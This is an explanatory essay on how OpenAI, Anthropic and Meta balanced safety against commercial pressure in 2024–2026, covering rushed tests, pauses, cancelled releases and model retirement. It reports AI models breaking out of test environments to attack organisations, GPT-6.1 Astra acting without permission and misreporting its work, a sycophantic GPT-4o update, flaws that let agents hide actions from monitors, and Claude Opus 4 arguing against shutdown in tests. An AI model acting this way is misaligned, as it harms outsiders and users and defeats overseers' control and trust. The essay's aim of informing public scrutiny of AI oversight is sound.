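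Mira Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board, according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said "no". The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, which Ilya Sutskever's memo to the board also mentioned. Murati's testimony is better evidence than the memo because she heard the claim from Altman himself. But her testimony is about whether the model needed a review, and it doesn't show that anyone had found the model unsafe.

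### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was the first big test of the company's new safety framework for catastrophic risks, such as help with making bioweapons. According to a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders set the launch date, and some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet it. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the Post. The testers did their work in a single week, despite complaints from employees, though Fortune's (2024) sources put the period at nine days.

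The employees were complaining about the time allowed. They did not claim to have found a dangerous ability, and many expected GPT-4o to pass. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, defended the result and said a week was enough to complete them, although the timing had been "squeezed". His colleagues had rehearsed and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

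In April the preparedness team had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the test results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This is good evidence that the leaders hadn't decided to ignore the results. But the plan would have worked only if one week of testing was long enough to reveal a danger and somebody had time to recognise it. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that its time for analysis would be limited.

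The evidence of haste is therefore strong, and OpenAI largely accepted it. The team's representative recalled saying, "Let's not do it again", and the company promised more time in future. There is no public evidence that executives released GPT-4o despite tests finding a serious danger, or that the model caused a catastrophe of the kind the tests covered. The good outcome doesn't fully justify the schedule, though, because OpenAI chose the release date before it knew the results.

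Other employees saw a wider problem. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with Sutskever, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Saunders had left in February, so he was presumably not describing the GPT-4o tests, but his account makes it less likely that those tests were an isolated case.

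Later lawsuits accuse OpenAI of releasing models too quickly and allege that ChatGPT encouraged users, including teenagers, to kill themselves. In *Musk v. Altman*, an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, Groza (2026) treats the lawsuits as part of a pattern of commercial logic winning at the company. Their claims are allegations, and they concern a different danger from the one the preparedness team was testing for. Another month of bioweapons tests would not have shown how GPT-4o behaved towards someone in distress.

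### The update that users liked

OpenAI had a problem of this second kind in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

During training, OpenAI rates a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. In this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

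An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total and user ratings for the rest, the honest answer scores higher, 7.6 to 6.3. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4, and the model learns to flatter without being told to.

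Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which compared their reactions with those of users who didn't have it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and others were more worried about the change in its tone and style. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific test for it. The company considered holding back the update because of the testers' impressions, but launched it because users had reacted well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

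The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The company acknowledged that this kind of behaviour could raise safety concerns for people's mental health, but it did not identify anyone the update had injured or name the person who approved the launch.

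The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the human testers. Of the three releases, this is the clearest case of OpenAI considering its own testers' doubts and setting them aside. But the doubts were mild, and OpenAI did not report that any tester had recommended stopping the launch. The testers may also have had little power to stop it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, and the company used tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress.

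OpenAI did not blame a deadline either. It launched the update because users liked it. User approval is sensible to measure, but it is also a commercial incentive, so a launch can go wrong for commercial reasons even when nobody is in a hurry. The main evidence for this is OpenAI's own account, and the company may find it less embarrassing to admit to a bad measurement than to a rush. It has since promised to treat behaviour such as deception and sycophancy as a reason to block a launch, even if A/B tests look good.

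### A warning about monitoring

The clearest evidence of executives putting a schedule ahead of a safety warning comes from OpenAI's internal tests in 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report, describes emails in which two employees told top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security protocols.

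Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked several organisations, including Hugging Face. Better monitoring might have helped. *Who Can Say No?* reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. However, the employees' emails are not public, so it is impossible to know whether the changes they wanted would have caught the problem.

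The Times saw the messages, so its report doesn't depend only on what anonymous employees remember. It shows a specific warning, a reply citing the schedule, and no added protections. Whether this was an override depends partly on the employees' jobs. If they were responsible for securing the tests, executives overruled them. If they were raising a concern about someone else's work, the executives may have been relying on a different safety judgement. The dispute was about how to test the models, and the decision to release them came later.

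### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had tried to prevent such conflicts by committing itself in advance through its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with a version without this promise.

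Anthropic (2026) wrote that the old thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. This is a reasonable complaint about the science, but the problem also results from how quickly developers, including Anthropic, release models.

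Anthropic said that governments had acted slowly and that it might be impossible for one developer to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the policy's purpose.

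Anthropic argues against pausing alone in its policy, warning that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive said more bluntly that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

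In the two-company game, Anthropic would be the developer that tests alone and gets 1. But its argument is about the public's safety as well as its own losses, so it needs more support. Suppose four developers each create 10 units of risk. If one pauses and the others don't change, the total falls from 40 to 30. Pausing increases the total only if it makes each of the other three riskier by more than 3.3 units, perhaps because they no longer face a careful competitor that sets an example. If the careful developer created only 4 units, the others would each need to become riskier by only a little more than 1.3 units. Nobody knows the real numbers. The argument could be right, but it depends on Anthropic being safer than its rivals and on its own launches not making them hurry.

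Critics can reply that the promise was valuable because it would apply when stopping was expensive. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, described it as a commitment to stop building models that the company could not keep safe. Anthropic already had competitors when it made that commitment in 2023. It had hoped that governments and other developers would agree on the risks by the time the strictest rules applied, and when they did not, it removed the promise. In her article on OpenAI, Groza argues more generally that voluntary commitments give way as commercial pressure builds.

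The new policy adds some protections. Anthropic must publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances. But the roadmap's goals are not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them. Outsiders will probably learn more about the risks than before, but have less assurance that the company will stop if they become too great.

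No public evidence shows that Anthropic's executives dropped the promise in order to release a particular model over a safety officer's objection. The company says it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels, and that it applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. But the change makes a future override harder to identify, because executives who continue training a model without adequate safeguards may no longer be breaking the company's rules. Those rules can also change quickly. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July 2026.

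## When have companies held a model back despite the cost?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, yet within seven months both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their training. Developers have also delayed models, limited them to selected customers, or cancelled them. These cases show that companies don't always put commercial interests first. They are weaker evidence that companies will put safety first when doing so is expensive, because most of the delays lasted only weeks and the companies have published few figures for the cost.

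### Two early restrictions

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news stories. OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared people would use it for spam and disinformation. It first published a version about a twelfth the size, then two larger ones, and in November it released the full weights, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had trained and published a similar model. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. The delay cost the company little because it had no products to sell.

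In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations but not to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The organisations were meant to repair important systems before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic had a large business by then, so it had more to lose than OpenAI did in 2019. But a very powerful model is expensive to run, and a company that is short of computing power gives up less by limiting access.

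### OpenAI's two pauses

After OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments in July 2026, the company paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for completing tasks. The pause lasted two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, apparently after the pause ended. OpenAI wanted time to strengthen the isolated environments where it trains models and to monitor more of the models' activity. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), while OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

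On 7 August, OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's safety framework, first published in 2023, required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. This is good evidence that a written commitment can affect a flagship product, but OpenAI decided for itself when Astra had crossed the threshold and when the safeguards were good enough.

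OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. It estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Under OpenAI's rules, the monitors alert the safety, security and research teams when they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Those teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

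OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). On 3 September, 27 days after the warning of 7 August, it began giving GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to reach paying ChatGPT users within days (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). It initially restricted the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

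OpenAI had some evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor. In one set of tests, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own results, and they don't show how much of the improvement came from the delay.

Less than three weeks after Astra's release began, another OpenAI model under development gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, then resumed both 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its defences. The agents found ways to escape their isolated environments and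 reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws. It has since adopted the principle that frontier training should have no live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

It is hard to tell whether 11 days was enough. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told both organisations it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but on 22 October they said they had not verified the repairs.

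### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. This was a larger commercial step than either pause because the product was nearly finished. The confirmation came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models.

The new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at writing and at completing long tasks without help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's report. But it was less honest about what it had and had not done, went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within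 its authority and describing its work (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Jain also described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from being "lazy", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. Persistence makes a model more useful, but the obstacle it meets may be a security control or a missing permission. OpenAI could therefore have presented some of the model's behaviour as progress, but it chose not to.

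The cancellation probably cost OpenAI less than it might have, because customers could buy other new models while the company worked on a replacement. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, and more were on the way.

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation and about two to seven weeks later than an October launch would have been. The replacement also reached the critical level for cyber capability, and it was OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it behaved badly, not because it was too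 capable, and soon released a more capable model that it judged acceptable.

### Anthropic and Meta

In mid-August, Anthropic argued that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, it disclosed that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The two statements can be consistent, because a company can pause some environments and still train the same model in others. But they make the public contrast between a pausing OpenAI and a confident Anthropic seem weaker.

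Anthropic later delayed pre-training a recent model to allow for more security, a spokesperson told Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. A delay then can hold up all the later stages, but Anthropic did not say how long this one lasted.

Meta is a weaker example. In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse family over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together, so it supported his argument for letting each company decide for itself.

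### Who made these decisions

| Case | Who decided, and who pressed for it | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI; no outside order known | Little revenue, since it had no products |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic; individual roles not public | Some lost sales, amount not public |
| OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI; Altman defended it, but who pressed for it is not public | Delayed research and extra computing power; no total published |
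| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI; the board's part is not public | 11 days of affected training and internal use |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, after its researchers flagged problems; final decision-maker not public | A delayed product; amount not public |
| Anthropic's training environments | Anthropic; individual roles not public | Several weeks of affected work; amount not public |
| Meta's Muse model | Meta; Zuckerberg announced it, but who pressed for it is not public | Not public |

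No public evidence shows that a government, investor or court ordered any of these delays. In Astra's case, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans. OpenAI's researchers seem to have had more influence. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that they flagged the model's behaviour during testing. On 10 August, Dan Shipper, who runs the software and media company Every, described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers to Axios in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI announced its training pause eight days later, but the pause had probably begun by the time Shipper spoke, so his remark does not show that researchers pressed for it.

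The role of OpenAI's board is less clear. The company wrote in November that its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about a model's safety, and that the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. That committee can halt a release, but OpenAI has not said whether the committee recommended the cancellation, approved it or was only told about it.

Founders ran all three companies in 2026. Forkast reports that Altman told TIME that getting AI safety right was "more important than any company's momentum". He did not have to persuade an owner who wanted the model released. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so its other shareholders could not have outvoted him. These cases therefore show that executives can choose caution, but not what would happen if a founder wanted to hold back a model and a new owner or a hostile board wanted to release it.

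### Could one company slow down alone?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. According to the extracts in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), he argued that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, but that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but thought that slowing the whole frontier would take cooperation.

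Amodei argues that a company can control its own pace but not its rivals'. If it slows and they don't, it may lose its place at the frontier, and somebody else will soon build the dangerous model anyway. Companies in democratic countries could agree on a slower pace, but their governments will want them to stay ahead of China. *Who Can Say No?* reports that Amodei considers the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely. Altman and Musk endorsed his essay, and Hassabis said its direction was right.

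If the leading company pauses alone, it delays the world's first next-generation model by the length of its pause or the length of its lead over its nearest rival, whichever is shorter. Suppose its lead is six weeks. A two-week pause delays that model by two weeks, but a 20-week pause delays it by only six, because the rival gets there by then. The other 14 weeks hold up only the company that paused. A pause by the second-place company does not delay the first model at all. GPT-2 fits this pattern, because OpenAI's lead lasted about six months before somebody else published a comparable model.

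The obvious objection to Amodei is that OpenAI had just slowed down alone and remained competitive. It announced its August pause days after Anthropic had said it did not need one, and it still released one of the world's strongest models on 3 September. After a second pause and a cancelled release, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

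OpenAI's 11-day pause is a good answer to a company that says competition leaves it no choice. It is a weaker answer to Amodei, who was asking for a lasting slowdown, because a company can survive an 11-day pause much more easily than a year at half its rivals' pace. Anthropic and Meta were also delaying some of their work around that time, which probably reduced what OpenAI lost.

Whether one company's pause helps depends partly on which danger it is meant to reduce. When a company's own models attack outsiders during training, it can protect people by containing those models, even if every rival carries on as before. Its work may also help others. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and reported it so that others could install a corrected version. But if the danger is that competition will lead some company to build a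 system nobody can control, one company's restraint helps only while that company is ahead.

OpenAI's leaders seem to have reached a similar conclusion. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, called for "common limits" on AI development that laboratories could exceed only if they understood their models well enough. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Altman and Amodei both have an interest in rules that would restrain their competitors, and the claim that nobody can slow down alone is also a convenient excuse for carrying on. But OpenAI had already accepted delays of its own, so its call for common limits is more credible than it would have been a year earlier.

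### When caution makes commercial sense

Holding back a model makes commercial sense if the expected loss that the company avoids is greater than the revenue it gives up. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $200 million a week. A seven-week delay then costs $1.4 billion. If a serious incident would cost the company $30 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price, the delay pays for itself when it reduces the chance of an incident by about 4.7 percentage points. (These numbers are invented.)

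Now suppose the same incident would do $300 billion of damage in total. The delay is then worthwhile for the public even if it reduces the chance of the incident by only about half a percentage point. If the reduction falls between the public's threshold and the company's, the company is better off releasing the model even though the public would benefit from waiting. Liability can close some of this gap by making the company pay for more of the harm, but no company can pay out more than it owns, so liability is weakest against the disasters that worry safety researchers most.

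Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that laboratories whose models caused harm would face "incredible" civil and criminal liabilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. He did not think the fears about AI called for regulation. But it may be hard to prove which model caused a particular harm and whether its developer was at fault, and a company facing stiff competition may risk a lawsuit years later rather than lose sales now.

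Reputation gives a company a stronger incentive to withhold a model when customers can see its faults. A business that asks an AI agent to update its accounts wants to know what the agent changed, so GPT-6.1 Astra's misleading reports and tendency to exceed its authority were product defects as well as safety problems, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to withhold it. A model that served ordinary customers well but would help a terrorist would be a harder test of a company's willingness to hold it back, since few customers would notice the danger or leave because of it.

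A reckless company may also lose staff. Andrew Freedman, who leads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. Several senior people responsible for safety or ethics had already left. Replacing departing researchers would be slow, and some might join a rival.

A company preparing to sell shares to the public has a reason to move quickly, because it wants to show investors fast growth, and a reason to be cautious, because a serious incident could frighten them. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list in August, but only OpenAI announced a pause that month before Anthropic's disclosure on the 31st. In November, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A 1% fall from that valuation would reduce its value by $12.5 billion, far more than the hypothetical cost of a seven-week delay. OpenAI has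 since postponed its listing to 2027, which gives it more time to fix problems before it sells shares to the public.

Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November and named "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in its prospectus. Such a warning informs investors and makes it harder for them to complain later that the company hid the danger. On 24 November Mills reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price in early trading that day, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Investors may have worried about the danger or about the revenue Anthropic would lose by holding models back, or the fall may have had nothing to do with the report.

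A company can also lose less by withholding a model if it uses the model itself. Mills describes a debate at both companies about keeping future frontier models for internal use, perhaps selling products based on them without giving customers direct access. Anthropic could gain research results and publicity from a model it did not sell. For example, one of its mathematicians had already used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. But Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A model could still escape during internal use and harm outsiders, and unreleased models had been involved in the July attack on Hugging Face.

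## Who decides when a model is retired, and can its makers object?

Developers also retire released models, usually to free computing power for newer ones. The company's executives normally decide when, and a model's makers have no legal right to stop them. Customers have no such right either, but OpenAI's customers once got a popular model back by protesting.

### The stages of retirement

A company can withdraw a model from one product and keep it in another. OpenAI classes every model in its API as active, deprecated or shut down. A deprecated model still works, but OpenAI has announced a date for shutting it down. ChatGPT has a separate timetable, so OpenAI can remove a model from the app long before removing it from the API.

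| Stage | Who can still use the model | How the company could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from the app | API customers and the company's staff | Put it back on the app's menu |
| Removed from the API | Staff, and perhaps customers who pay for dedicated capacity | Reopen it to ordinary requests |
| Internal use only | Staff | Assign enough processors to serve the public again |
| Weights in storage | Nobody, until staff load the weights | Load the weights and restore the software around them |
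| Weights deleted | Nobody | Impossible, unless another copy exists |

OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice for most models and three months for specialised versions. Preview models may get only two weeks. It can shorten any of these periods for safety or legal reasons. OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5, ending on 11 December 2026, but three months' notice for the remaining API versions of GPT-4o, which it will shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's schedule includes no reason for the difference. Customers who have trained their own version of a model lose it on the same day as the original.

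### Storage and service

A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) takes up two terabytes at two bytes each, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. But to answer requests, the company has to hold the weights in the fast memory of specialised processors. If each processor has 192 gigabytes, the weights alone fill 11 of them, and the company might use 16 to leave room for users' conversations.

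Suppose, for illustration, that storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month and a processor costs $3 an hour. Storing a model's 2,000 gigabytes of weights then costs $480 a year, while keeping one copy running on 16 processors costs about $420,000. A popular model needs many copies, but its customers pay for them. An old model with few users still occupies at least one set of processors day and night.

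Anthropic retires old models to free capacity for new ones, according to its *Model deprecations*. The cost and complexity of keeping models available also rise roughly in line with the number of models, according to its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). Sam Altman gave a similar reason for limiting GPT-4.5 to OpenAI's most expensive personal subscription. He wrote that "it costs a lot of GPUs", the processors that run most AI models, in a post reproduced by Willison (2025). VentureBeat noted that GPT-5.1 was more capable than GPT-4o at a lower or comparable price, which left OpenAI less reason to keep GPT-4o for heavy commercial use.

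These costs explain why a company doesn't offer every old model to the public all the time, but they are a weaker reason for shutting researchers out completely. At the prices above, running the old model for one hour a month would cost less than $600 a year, plus the time of the engineers who set it up.

### GPT-4o's two withdrawals

In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without a transition period. Users complained that this disrupted their work, and many missed GPT-4o itself. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that the industry had judged new models mainly by their test scores and paid too little attention to people who relied on the old ones for work or companionship. Within a week, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for all paying users. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever withdrew it again.

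On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT a second time, and it did so on 13 February. The company said it had brought the model back because some subscribers liked its warmth and needed more time to move creative work to another model. It added that it had since improved the personality of its newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

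That 0.1% could still be hundreds of thousands of people, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. It may also understate demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. If the figure is a share of all users and one in twenty paid, then 2% of those who could choose the model did so.

OpenAI's public explanation for retiring GPT-4o did not mention danger to users. But in internal meetings, officials said they were retiring it partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move people to safer models, people briefed on the decision told the Journal. The Decoder reports that doctors had linked the model with psychotic delusions in some users. GPT-4o had also helped ChatGPT gain daily users in 2024 and 2025, so OpenAI once had a strong commercial reason to keep it.

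Users' attachment to GPT-4o does not show whether it was good for them. People who loved the model said it affirmed their feelings when they were in need. Lawyers for people who had been harmed blamed much the same behaviour, alleging that the model put long conversations ahead of safety. Other subscribers may have preferred it for writing stories. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some people tried to make their own replacements, which might have fewer safeguards than any model in ChatGPT.

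Safety was probably a real motive for the second withdrawal, because the officials cited it in private, where it could not improve the company's image. OpenAI may have left it out of the announcement because admitting it would have helped the people suing the company. But safety was not decisive in August 2025, when OpenAI restored GPT-4o after customers protested, even though it had already acknowledged that a sycophantic version of the model raised concerns about emotional over-reliance. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o in the API after February 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. API customers are often businesses that use a model for narrow tasks, which may be less risky, but developers can also use the API to build companion chatbots.

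### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

On 4 November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models that it uses heavily in-house but does not release. When Anthropic retires a model, it will write a report on the model's time in service and interview the model about its development and use. It will record any preferences the model expresses about future models, but it did not promise to act on them.

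Anthropic gave several reasons. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable, and researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones. The reason Anthropic called most speculative was that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

Anthropic also has a safety reason for handling retirement more gently. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced. It generally used ethical means, but sometimes took harmful actions when the scenario left no other option. Anthropic hopes that gentler handling of real retirements will make such behaviour less likely. Storing the old model's weights addresses only part of the problem, because Claude Opus 4 objected especially when the replacement did not share its values, and storage does not change the replacement's values.

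Anthropic first tried its retirement interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers were broadly neutral about being retired but included requests for a standard interview process and more help for users who valued a particular model. Anthropic wrote a standard procedure and published a support page.

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company kept it available after retirement to paying users of the Claude app and, on request, through the API. Anthropic chose Opus 3 for this because many users and researchers were fond of it, and it made no promise to do the same for other models. In its interview, the model expressed interest in sharing its thoughts outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog,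 the model agreed, and staff began to post its weekly essays, which they review but do not edit.

The Decoder treated the blog as another example of Anthropic humanising its models. A sceptic can explain the interview without supposing that the model has any experiences. Developers train language models on human writing, which contains many reflections on retirement and death, and then train them to adopt a certain character. Such training should produce thoughtful answers about retirement. The model's agreement to the blog is also poor evidence of a settled wish, because Anthropic proposed it. Interviewers could test whether the preference is stable by asking the same question in many ways, including some that invite the opposite answer, but even a stable preference could come from training alone. Anthropic concedes that the context of an interview and the model's trust in the company can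 bias the answers.

This criticism does not affect the research argument, because old models are useful for comparison whether or not they have feelings. But outside researchers normally lose access when Anthropic retires a model, and the company has said only that it hopes to make past models public again. Haggstrom notes in *On model weight preservation* that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the promise but wanted Anthropic to do more.

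Anthropic's promise to keep the weights is credible partly because storing a few terabytes will probably never strain its budget. By contrast, the company gave up its pledge to pause when that pledge became hard to keep. If Anthropic failed or another company absorbed it, however, the promise to keep the weights might lapse just when a new owner was deciding what to do with them.

### When a regulator orders deletion

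The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required several companies to delete models, usually because they obtained the training data illegally. FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter argued that companies should not profit from such data or from anything they build with it, according to Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024). The FTC first used this remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected data from Facebook users.

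A later case concerned Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. In February 2017 the company added a feature that sorted photos by the faces in them. In the Federal Register notice *Everalbum, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2021), the FTC alleged that a help article implied face recognition was off unless users turned it on. It was on by default in most places, and most users could not turn it off until April 2019. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts but kept them indefinitely, and that it used faces from customers' photos to develop face recognition technology, some of which it sold to businesses under the name Paravision.

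Everalbum agreed to a 20-year order in a settlement that the FTC approved by four votes to none. It had to delete the photos of people who had left, the face data it had created without consent, and any model it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' images. Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models, and in January 2022, by then renamed Paravision, it confirmed to the FTC that it had done so. Commissioner Rohit Chopra regretted that the company paid no penalty but welcomed the deletion, because the FTC had previously let Google and Facebook keep technology they had improved with improperly obtained data.

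An order with the words "in whole or in part" could require a frontier developer to delete its best model because of a small part of the training data. Frontier models learn from trillions of words, and no reliable method exists for removing one dataset's influence from the finished weights. The FTC has not publicly ordered the deletion of a frontier model, and it may have become less willing to restrict AI companies. In December 2025 it voted 2–0 to cancel an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, although that order did not concern deleting a model.

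Ordered deletion is a crude tool for safety because it can destroy a harmless model built from illegal data and may not cover a dangerous one built from lawful data. The 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid came closer to a safety judgement. The FTC alleged that the chain's face recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and the settlement required Rite Aid to delete models derived from customers' images.

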